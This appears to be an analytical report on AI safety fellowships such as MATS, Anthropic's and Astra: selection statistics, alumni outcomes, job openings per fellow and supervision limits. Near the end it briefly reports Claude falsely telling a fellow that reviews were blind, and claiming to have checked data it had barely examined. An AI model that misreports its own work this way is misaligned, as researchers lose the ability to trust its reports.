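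In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The announcement does not include the number of places. Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, has a similar programme called Astra. Astra's latest cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

These programmes overlap. Constellation manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides desks for OpenAI's fellows. Some mentors listed on Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page take part through Anthropic's or OpenAI's own programme, so adding up every programme's mentors would count some people twice.

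Smaller programmes have grown too. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, mostly in technical subjects. Żurek had not yet published the method behind this estimate.

MATS and Anthropic probably account for fewer than 600 of the 2,000 people in Żurek's estimate. Many of the others may be in much lighter programmes. SPAR took about 300 people in one recent round, but it is remote, pays no stipend and lets people take part alongside other work. If the estimate includes programmes like SPAR, a large share of the 2,000 do not have a funded, full-time placement.

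### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed selection figures come from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses dated May 2026. It names no author but is almost certainly MATS's own work, because it draws on applicants' records and mentors' private ratings of fellows, which outsiders would not normally have. It was also written to plan selection for the autumn cohort, and its totals match the number of fellows and mentors on MATS's official site.

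The tables on this website deserve more trust than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. The commentary puts the share of applicants at the mentor stage whom mentors went on to rank at about 30%, for instance, while the table gives 24%. The table, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, shows how 2,203 applications led to 126 offers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
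|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list.

MATS first used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short, then used one to score the remaining applications. On the empirical track, which covers experimental research and attracted the most applicants, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS then multiplied the research part by 0.85 for applicants whose experience was in an area neighbouring the projects they had applied for, and by 0.6 for those whose experience was in a distant area.

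This lowers the total score of someone changing fields. To use invented scores, suppose a physicist gets 8 out of 10 for each of research, technical skills and soft skills. The research score drops to 4.8 because the research was in a distant field, so the total is 6.4. An applicant with the same technical and soft skills but directly relevant research would need a research score of only 4.8 to get the same total.

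Mentors assessed applicants only after this, so most applicants never reached a mentor. Żurek writes that people who run fellowships are usually very sceptical of using AI to review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches, but MATS used it for considerably more than that.

### Whether it has become harder to get in

In summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 of its 461 applicants, or 15%. By summer 2026, offers had risen by 83% and applications almost fivefold, so an application was 2.6 times as likely to succeed in 2023 as in 2026.

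That comparison probably exaggerates the change. In 2023, most mentors set difficult questions and tasks, and MATS accepted that these would put off some promising people. In 2026, MATS gathered a large pool at the first stage and narrowed it later. Mentors then chose from 804 people, and MATS made offers to 16% of them, almost the same share as in 2023. But those 804 had already beaten most of the other applicants, so they faced stronger competition than the 461 did in 2023. The real change lies between the two comparisons.

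Most of the recent rise in applications came all at once. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives these counts of completed applications:

| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Summer 2026 was also the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving each research group to review its own. If this made applying easier, part of the jump in applications came from the new process rather than from greater interest.

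About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The totals for different cohorts therefore count some of the same people.

According to Żurek, many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many also leave some places unfilled. Both can happen because programmes and mentors set a minimum standard. In summer 2023, one MATS mentor took nobody because no applicant met their standard. Adding places will therefore not always add an equal number of beginners.

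### How well programmes can spot good researchers

MATS's records suggest that its application process poorly predicts how well fellows will do. In three cohorts, a coding test predicted fairly well who would get in, but fellows' scores were almost unrelated to their mentors' later ratings. The whole application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

These results cover only people MATS accepted, almost all of whom could program well. The test might therefore still separate strong from weak applicants in the full pool, but it doesn't help much in choosing between strong ones.

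*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes similar evidence from outside MATS. A senior researcher looked back at early judgements of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Many people who narrowly miss a fellowship would probably have done about as well as those who narrowly got one.

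MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of previous AI safety activity on an application, such as courses and research programmes, predicted whether a mentor would rank the applicant only slightly better than a coin toss. The count was crude, because it treated a year of serious research and a short placement alike.

Applicants' views about AI risk mattered more. The application asked people to put a set of risks in order, and MATS compared their answers with its own. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose answers were closest to MATS's, compared with 3.8% in the fifth whose answers were furthest away. Much of this difference arose before the mentor stage, and people who agree with MATS may also be better prepared in other ways.

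### Are fellows still beginners?

The growth in fellowships does little for graduates if most new places go to experienced people. The best figures on who gets in are from summer 2023, when about 37% of MATS fellows had a bachelor's degree or less, 40% had a master's or were studying for one, and 23% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Roughly a third were students.

Education is only a rough measure of experience, because a software engineer with ten years in industry may have only a bachelor's degree and a doctoral student may never have had a job. When MATS asked its 2023 fellows what they would otherwise have done that summer, common answers were working at a technology company, studying independently and doing independent research, so some of them could evidently have had a paid technical job.

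Applicants became slightly more qualified between summer 2024 and winter 2026. The share with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%, and the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. MATS's table then shows the doctoral share dropping to 8% in summer 2026, but this is probably an error, because the percentages for that summer add up to only 75%. These figures are for applicants, and fellows may differ.

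Anthropic originally designed its fellowship mainly for mid-career technical professionals moving into AI safety, although people at any career stage could apply. It now tells applicants they don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. The fellowship is therefore open to beginners, but these requirements don't show how many beginners get in.

Some of the youngest fellows already have research experience. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who had worked on AI control with Redwood Research and had arranged a research project at another safety organisation. This person is at entry level by years of work, but few other undergraduates have comparable experience.

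In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine advanced programmes and found that 12% of people had already done another fellowship. At MATS the figure was 15%. The real shares are probably higher, because Clay found that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes, but most of these people still seem to have been doing their first fellowship.

Fellowships therefore still take people who are new to AI safety, including some who are new to work. The figures don't show what share of 2026 fellows had less than two years of relevant experience, or whether that share has fallen since 2023.

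### What fellows do next

MATS reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that about 10% founded organisations. Figures like these depend on what counts as work and on who replies, as an earlier survey shows. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment or related research. This included people doing research without an employer, who made up 29% of respondents, while the other 49% had a job or internship.

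If the 72 people who replied were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't reply. About 35 of those who replied had a job or internship in the field. The share of all alumni with one would be 22% if none of the other 85 did, and 76% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey is weak evidence of the true share because more than half of the alumni didn't reply. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each person worked, so its later 80% figure may rest on fuller records.

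A 2025 survey of MATS alumni got 123 replies, but MATS warns that it overrepresents those who are successful and still involved with the programme. Some cohorts had as few as four respondents, so one person's new job could change a cohort's result by 25 percentage points. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people chose better research or technical skills and 30 chose a stronger CV, so the programme's name may have helped many fellows about as much as its training.

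Clay also estimated from LinkedIn profiles that about 80% of fellows were still in AI safety. The estimate covers programmes other than MATS and doesn't rely on surveys. But Clay judged quickly, and without a formal definition, whether each person's work counted as AI safety, and calls the result only a rough indication. The profiles included people still on a fellowship. People who had left the field might also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would inflate the share.

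About 11% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards (20% for ERA and 7% for MATS). They were working in AI safety but still didn't have a lasting job in it. Clay also estimated that about 4.5% had joined frontier labs outside the safety teams.

Anthropic has described its results in several ways. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a copy of an older version of its programme page, gives a figure for the first cohort only. Anthropic's advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 gives a figure for offers.

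| Where the figure appeared | Who it covers | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier programme page | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full-time | Over 40% |
| Advert for May and July 2026 cohorts | Previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer | Over 40% |
| Advert published in July 2026 | Previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer | 25–50% |
| Programme page, autumn 2026 | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety | Over 35% |

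Offers outnumber hires because some people turn offers down. The 25% to 50% range presumably runs from the least successful cohort to the most successful. Together, the figures suggest that the share of fellows Anthropic hires has stayed fairly steady, perhaps with a small decline.

The number of fellows Anthropic has hired has grown a great deal. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, a hiring rate of over 40% means Anthropic hired at least five or so. If 150 to 200 fellows had finished by autumn 2026, a rate of over 35% means it hired at least 53 to 70. The LinkedIn analysis of Anthropic's engineers found only about ten former alignment fellows among those with less than six years' experience. Many of the fellows Anthropic has hired must therefore be researchers rather than engineers, have longer careers, or have joined after that analysis in June.

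Astra's headline result is that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Constellation still used that figure to advertise the September 2026 cohort, although another cohort had started in January.

### How much of this is due to the fellowship

None of these figures shows how many fellows would have found similar work anyway. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. At least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

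Programmes choose motivated and able people, so some fellows would have entered the field anyway. For example, if 80 out of 100 fellows end up in the field, but so do 60 out of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, the fellowship has added 20 people rather than 80. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this committed are the most likely to have entered the field without a fellowship.

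Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to get people into the field as fast as possible, including people who might have got there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Founding an organisation can create jobs for many people, and a count of alumni working in the field does not measure that effect.

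If a former fellow gets a job that another good candidate would otherwise have taken, the fellowship has changed who works in the field but not how many people do. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had studied this effect. It matters most for junior research posts, where employers already have many applicants.

### Why older cohorts are a poor guide to 2026

MATS trained 446 people in roughly its first four years. If Żurek's estimate is right, fellowships across the field will train more than four times as many in 2026 alone. Early fellows looked for work when far fewer people had similar training, so an 80% result for them does not mean that a 2026 fellow has an 80% chance.

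Early fellows have also had longer to find a job. Those who finished in summer 2023 have had more than three years, compared with a few months for those who finished in August 2026. Time can also make a large difference to how many fellows have published. In the 2025 survey, 75% of the 20 respondents in one winter 2024–25 group had published something since MATS, compared with 33% of the 18 in a summer 2025 group, who were answering soon after their programme or while still working on their projects.

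The jobs that fellows train for may be changing too. Kidd has said that MATS mainly places people as Iterators, and the employers MATS interviewed expect to need less junior work of that kind within a few years. Fellows who trained for this work in 2023 started their careers before coding agents could do much of it.

Anthropic's publication figures also fell as its programme grew. In its advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. By autumn, it reported that over 65% had published work from their fellowship. The wording may explain part of the difference, since papers can take months to be published and recent fellows have had less time. The small first group may also have done unusually well.

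### Fellowships compared with junior jobs

The pay is good at some programmes. The last column shows what each stipend would come to over a full year.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel | $65,000 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $101,000 |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US, plus benefits | $200,000 |

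Fellows are not paid for a full year, however. An Anthropic fellow receives about $67,000 over four months. If finding the next job takes another four months, the fellow's pay over those eight months averages about $100,000 a year. A MATS fellow who also searched for four months would average about $27,000 a year, not counting free housing and meals.

Some programmes have shortened their placements. Anthropic's pilot fellowship lasted six months, but the current one lasts four. MATS's first autumn cohort lasted ten weeks, compared with 12 for the summer cohort. Counting fellows therefore overstates how much paid research time these programmes provide. The 120 people in MATS's summer cohort get about as much research time in total as 28 people in year-long jobs.

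The extension at MATS changes this considerably, because about three-quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months with funding. According to MATS's *Winter 2023* page, the programme has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who apply to stay. If 90 of the 120 summer fellows stay, they would add 45 to 90 years of full-time work. For them, MATS lasts about 9 to 15 months in total, much like a fixed-term junior research job.

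Fellowships offer less security than most jobs. Anthropic tells applicants that it does not guarantee fellows a full-time offer and cannot currently sponsor their visas, although it does sponsor visas for many employees. Constellation, by contrast, helps Astra fellows with visas, and roughly half of MATS fellows are international.

Fellows also have much less access to a lab's own systems than junior employees do. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and tools any customer can buy. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its models but have no access to its internal systems. A junior employee could gain the experience with unreleased products that labs want for product safety roles, but a fellow mostly can't.

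Fellows may also learn less from the people around them than junior employees do. Anthropic's fellows work from home or from shared offices in Berkeley and London, which mentors visit. A junior employee would sit among the company's researchers and could pick up much more tacit knowledge. MATS tries to fill such gaps by having every fellow work with research managers, as *Applying to MATS* explains. Mentors benefit too. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of the research managers.

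### Whether fellowships are replacing junior jobs

Employers have good reasons to prefer a fellow to a new junior employee. Applications are a poor guide to how someone will perform, and a bad hire takes up a senior researcher's limited time for much longer than a bad fellow does. After working with a fellow for four months, a mentor knows far more about them than an interview could show. MATS covers the stipend and its mentors volunteer their time, so the employer doesn't pay for the trial. This partly solves the problem in Garicano and Rayo's model, in which firms avoid training juniors who might leave.

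For the strongest applicants, a fellowship may be a substitute for a job they couldn't get. In the discussion with Thomas-Walters, Kidd argued that the best people would presumably take a full-time job at a leading safety organisation immediately if offered one, because MATS pays less and carries less prestige. Other fellows use the programme to test a new field, and might not want a permanent job in it yet.

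The timing at Anthropic fits the idea that fellowships have replaced some junior hiring. The company started its fellowship in March 2025, and the junior share of its technical hires has fallen sharply since early that year. It also has no internships, so the fellowship is an obvious way for managers to try out new people.

But junior hiring fell in technical jobs across Anthropic, while the fellowship focused on safety and security until July 2026. Even if safety teams hired fellows instead of other juniors, that could explain only a small part of the fall. Some of the juniors Anthropic still hires may also be former fellows, in which case the fellowship has helped keep entry-level jobs open there.

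## How newcomers get in, and how many the field can absorb

Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, but the whole field had only 1,100 to 1,400 people in the most recent counts. About 80% of earlier fellows reportedly stayed in AI safety. At that rate, even 2,000 new fellows would add 1,600 people to the field and more than double its size in a year. Between 2022 and 2025, it grew by about 40% a year at most.

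Many of this year's fellows who want a job in the field will therefore have to wait or work elsewhere. Nobody has collected the data needed to tell how many. Estimates range from one opening for every 18 job-seeking fellows to almost one each, depending on the assumptions, and job adverts suggest the true figure is well below one each.

### Openings per fellow

The number of people who join the field in a year equals its growth in headcount plus the number who leave it altogether. Moves within the field cancel out, because someone who leaves METR for Apollo Research fills one post and vacates another.

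The low case below covers only technical staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 620 in September 2025, and a year of 21% growth would bring that to 750. The high case covers jobs of every kind, since some fellows go into policy or operations. It starts from 1,400, the total using Bloomberg's larger figures for the labs, and adds a year of 40% growth. That rate is probably too high, given the changes to the list since 2022. But an academic who commented on the 2025 count said it missed many people who do safety work at places that don't call themselves safety organisations.

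The share of people who leave the field each year and the share of new posts that go to former fellows are both guesses, though MATS's alumni numbers give a rough idea of the second. If 80% of its 446 alumni worked in the field, they would make up about 360 people in a field of 1,400, or roughly a quarter. Counting alumni of other programmes would raise that share.

Some fellows don't look for a job when they finish. Clay found in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that 11% went on to another fellowship, and that the share was 20% at ERA. Others return to a degree. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that 20% of MATS fellows did not yet have a bachelor's degree. The high case assumes that half of fellows return to a degree or an existing job, since some programmes are part-time.

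| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 750 | 1,960 |
| Growth over the year | 21%, or 158 | 40%, or 784 |
| People who leave the field | 5%, or 38 | 10%, or 196 |
| New entrants | 196 | 980 |
| New entrants who have held a fellowship | 50%, or 98 | 75%, or 735 |
| Fellows who finish | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Left after 11% or 20% do another fellowship | 2,225 | 1,600 |
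| Left after 20% or 50% return to a degree or job | 1,780 | 800 |
| Openings per fellow looking for a job | 0.055 | 0.92 |

Neither case is a forecast, because the assumptions in each column all push the result in the same direction. The low case is somewhat too pessimistic because it compares technical posts with fellows of every kind. Both cases are too optimistic in another respect, because they leave out people from earlier cohorts who are still looking for jobs.

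The estimate depends most on the field's size and growth. Using the high case's 980 entrants in the low case raises it to 0.28 openings per fellow, or about one opening for every four fellows. Changing only the number of job-seeking fellows raises it to 0.12.

Job adverts provide a check on these figures. Weronika's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers an average of 1,218 listings a year. In the high case, newcomers would need to fill the equivalent of 80% of them, which seems far too many given how often employers ask for experience. If the 6% early-career share in AIS Hiring Snapshot applied to all the listings, about 73 a year would be explicitly for beginners, fewer than the low case's 98 posts. However, fellows can also get jobs that aren't explicitly for beginners.

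Fellows can also create jobs by founding organisations, as about 10% of MATS's early alumni did. But a new organisation still needs someone who can supervise any juniors it hires.

### How supervision limits the number of juniors

Suppose the field has S senior researchers, each of whom can supervise m juniors, and a junior takes t years to become senior. The field then has room for S × m juniors at a time, and a fraction 1/t of those places comes free each year:

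new juniors a year = S × m / t

If 200 senior researchers each train two juniors for four years, there are 400 training places, and 100 open each year. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the number of openings depends on how many juniors each senior trains (m) and how long training takes (t).

| Juniors per senior (m) | Years to become senior (t) | New juniors a year |
|---|---|---|
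| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 150 |
| 1 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 133 |
| 2 | 6 | 67 |

The formula does not include the number of applicants, so doubling the number of fellows would not change junior hiring unless the larger pool let employers choose people who need less supervision or learn faster.

AI tools could raise or lower m. If juniors take their routine questions to an agent, a senior might manage three juniors instead of two. But agents need supervision too. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow who attended from January to March 2026 described running two experiments at once with separate copies of Claude. When the fellow tried four, all of them had critical flaws, which the fellow blamed on being unable to keep track of so many. Suppose a senior has six hours a week for supervision and each junior needs three. If directing agents takes three of those hours, m falls from two to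 one and the field's yearly intake halves.

The effect on t is just as uncertain. The same fellow learned to run an experiment on 32 chips for half an hour instead of two chips for eight hours, which uses the same computing but gives an answer the same morning. Running more experiments could speed up learning. But detailed feedback from the mentors still came mainly at a weekly meeting of just under an hour, where the fellow sometimes found out that a full day's work could never have succeeded. If juniors learn mainly from conversations like these, faster experiments don't shorten training much.

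Juniors could even take longer to become independent if they trust agents too much. The fellow asked Claude to arrange blind reviews of datasets, so that the reviewer would not know what behaviour to expect. Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name and then reported that the review was blind. Catching such mistakes teaches juniors to judge research, and they may learn very little if they accept the report.

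### What gets newcomers hired

Because supervision is scarce, employers look for evidence that a newcomer won't need much of it. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 valued having worked with a candidate, or a strong reference from a trusted colleague, above credentials, job interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

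This makes a fellowship unusually valuable to people without an impressive CV. The fellow in the 2026 account had no doctorate, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference. The fellow thought that, for someone in that position, earning a good reference from a mentor was worth far more than applying for jobs during the programme. Most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays and several more hours at weekends.

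MATS's interviewees said that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Yet some of them also wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A short trial can show whether someone fits a team, but it is unlikely to show much about their research taste.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A strong record could come from years of professional experience or a few impressive projects, so beginners are not automatically excluded.

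Producing an impressive project alone can be expensive, though. The MATS fellow had expected to pay for experiments out of a salary, but later decided this was largely impossible. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing a week for each fellow, and a few who trained models with reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 of computing a month. Colleagues also steered the MATS fellow away from two projects that other researchers were already pursuing but had not published. Someone working alone would probably have spent weeks on them. Projects that don't involve training models cost much less but are just as easy to duplicate by accident.

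Employers also want people who can quickly find their way around a large codebase and work on it with others. Some told MATS that fellowships should give fellows a large codebase to practise on. Liu, a doctoral student due to graduate in May, called the search for alignment work "super challenging" in a February entry in *job diary* (2026). Liu had learned from fine-tuning language models how much safety research depends on engineering, such as speeding up experiments and working out why they crash. AI agents can now do more of this work, and Kidd says some companies let candidates use AI in coding interviews.

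People who got in often took several steps. *How I made my career choices* describes a path from a doctorate in AI safety to MATS and its extension, then to briefly leading an independent research group, and then to jobs at the Center on Long-Term Risk and on Arcadia Impact's alignment team. Testing different kinds of work took about a year and a half. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, by a career changer whom MATS later hired, describes considering nearly 120 opportunities and sending 24 applications in 2024. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives the quicker example of Cody Rushing, who was working with Redwood Research while still an undergraduate. But that page advertises the programme, and people who fail to get in are less likely to write about their attempts.

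Relying on references disadvantages people who have never worked with anyone the employer knows. MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a standard evaluation of qualities such as independence and research taste. *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggests joint recruitment and shared lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment. It says applicants may together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. At three hours each, the 670 people who applied for one special projects job would have spent about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Shared assessments would reduce that waste but wouldn't create more jobs.

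### Experience first, or entry now

Some advisers think most newcomers should gain experience elsewhere first. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says readers will probably need to build up skills, contacts and credentials, though perhaps not for long. Kidd says that people with research experience do much better at MATS on average, and that staying in academia through a doctorate is a strong option for many. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that someone who had spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

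Others think there isn't time for a doctorate. *Policy career planning* argues that spending six years on one makes sense only if the field still looks much the same at the end. One begun in autumn 2026 would finish in 2032. Todd cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who estimated a 60% chance that AI research and development is automated by the end of 2028. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need less junior technical work by some point between 2027 and 2030.

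A first-year university student tried to settle the question with invented numbers in *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. The figures below are units of impact:

| | AI transforms the world very soon | It takes somewhat longer |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the field now | 5 | 2 |
| Build foundations first | 0 | 50 |

If the two futures are equally likely, entering now is worth 3.5 on average and building foundations is worth 25. Entering now is worth more only if the chance of very fast progress is above about 91%.

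The result depends almost entirely on the value of 50 given to building foundations in the slower future. If that value were 10, the threshold would drop to about 62%, close to Clark's estimate for 2028. The 50 would also be too high if AI learned to do the work the student had trained for. The 2 is based on the assumption that someone who enters now gains little lasting skill, but a good junior job also builds foundations.

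Todd takes a position between the two sides. People become more able to help as they gain experience, but each year's work may matter less as more people join the field and AI advances. The best time to aim for is when these two effects balance, which is later for a student than for someone already established. This principle seems right, but setting a date requires a forecast of AI progress, and forecasters disagree by decades.

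Some evidence supports gaining experience first. Anthropic mostly hires experienced engineers, and many of its technical staff came from outside machine learning. The median MATS fellow is 27, so a typical fellow has probably spent several years working or studying after a first degree. But only about 15% of fellows have a doctorate, so people can become competitive in less time than it takes to earn one.

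Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants to MATS in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of the difference to the early stages. But even among people who reached the mentor stage on the empirical track, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants. Extra time may have helped, but people who nearly got in the first time are also more likely to reapply.

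Experience in another field often isn't enough to get into AI safety. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a first-person account by someone with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford, five years as a software developer, a master's from a well-connected Canadian policy school and a government internship. Officials and researchers said the writer sounded extremely well qualified, but applications to government and AI safety organisations led to no interviews. The writer lived in Canada, where there were few suitable jobs, and had never worked in AI governance. One case proves little, but it fits what the 18 experienced professionals reported in interviews. It also makes Todd's claim that people can move into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months look optimistic.

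Graduates whom safety organisations turn away can gain experience elsewhere only if other employers hire beginners. ADP payroll records suggest that technology companies are cutting junior hiring too.

The argument for entering now has a similar weakness, because waiting sets back only someone who could get in today. In the low case, about 17 of every 18 job-seeking fellows would not find a post that year, however urgent the work was. Most of them would realistically be choosing between getting experience elsewhere and doing another fellowship or unpaid research.

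### Whether the field will run short of seniors

Today's juniors are the obvious source of future supervisors, so hiring fewer juniors now could leave the field short of supervisors later. Suppose the field hires 50 juniors a year instead of 100 for four years, and half of all juniors would eventually have become supervisors. The field would end up with 100 fewer supervisors. If each supervisor trains two juniors at a time, for four years each, those 100 supervisors could have taken on 50 new juniors a year, so a temporary cut in hiring would make the next generation smaller too.

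Fellowships provide only part of the experience a researcher needs to become senior. If that takes four years, a three-month fellowship covers a sixteenth of it. The rest has to come from fellowship extensions, doctorates or jobs. The field could therefore train thousands of beginners a year and still produce few people able to supervise them.

One reply is that AI may do senior researchers' work by the time new juniors become senior. Kidd describes much of the field as working towards an "alignment MVP", a term from Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. It means an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Under the four-year assumption, juniors hired in 2027 would become senior in 2031. If the field builds such a system before then, it may need far fewer of them.

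Critics object that any system capable enough to do this would already be dangerous. Kidd points out that coding agents have weakened this objection, because they do a great deal of useful software work without having caused a catastrophe. Critics also object that alignment research requires a kind of taste that AI systems lack, which is harder to dismiss. The Claude models the MATS fellow used in early 2026 wrote working code very quickly, but they treated evidence against a result as noise and claimed to have checked data they had barely looked at. Newer models may do this less. But if people can't tell whether an AI system's alignment research is sound, they need experienced researchers to check it, and Kidd expects checking to remain important.

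Training juniors to guard against a shortage takes senior researchers' time. A senior researcher who spends three hours a week with each of two juniors uses 15% of a 40-hour week. People who expect the decisive years to come before 2029 would rather spend that time on research, especially if agents can run the experiments juniors used to run. But if powerful AI takes longer, a field that stopped training people in 2027 would need about four years to make up for it.

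The field could also recruit senior researchers from other fields, as Anthropic is trying to do with its Residency. The placement is short, but someone who has already run a laboratory may not need four years of alignment research experience to become a useful supervisor.
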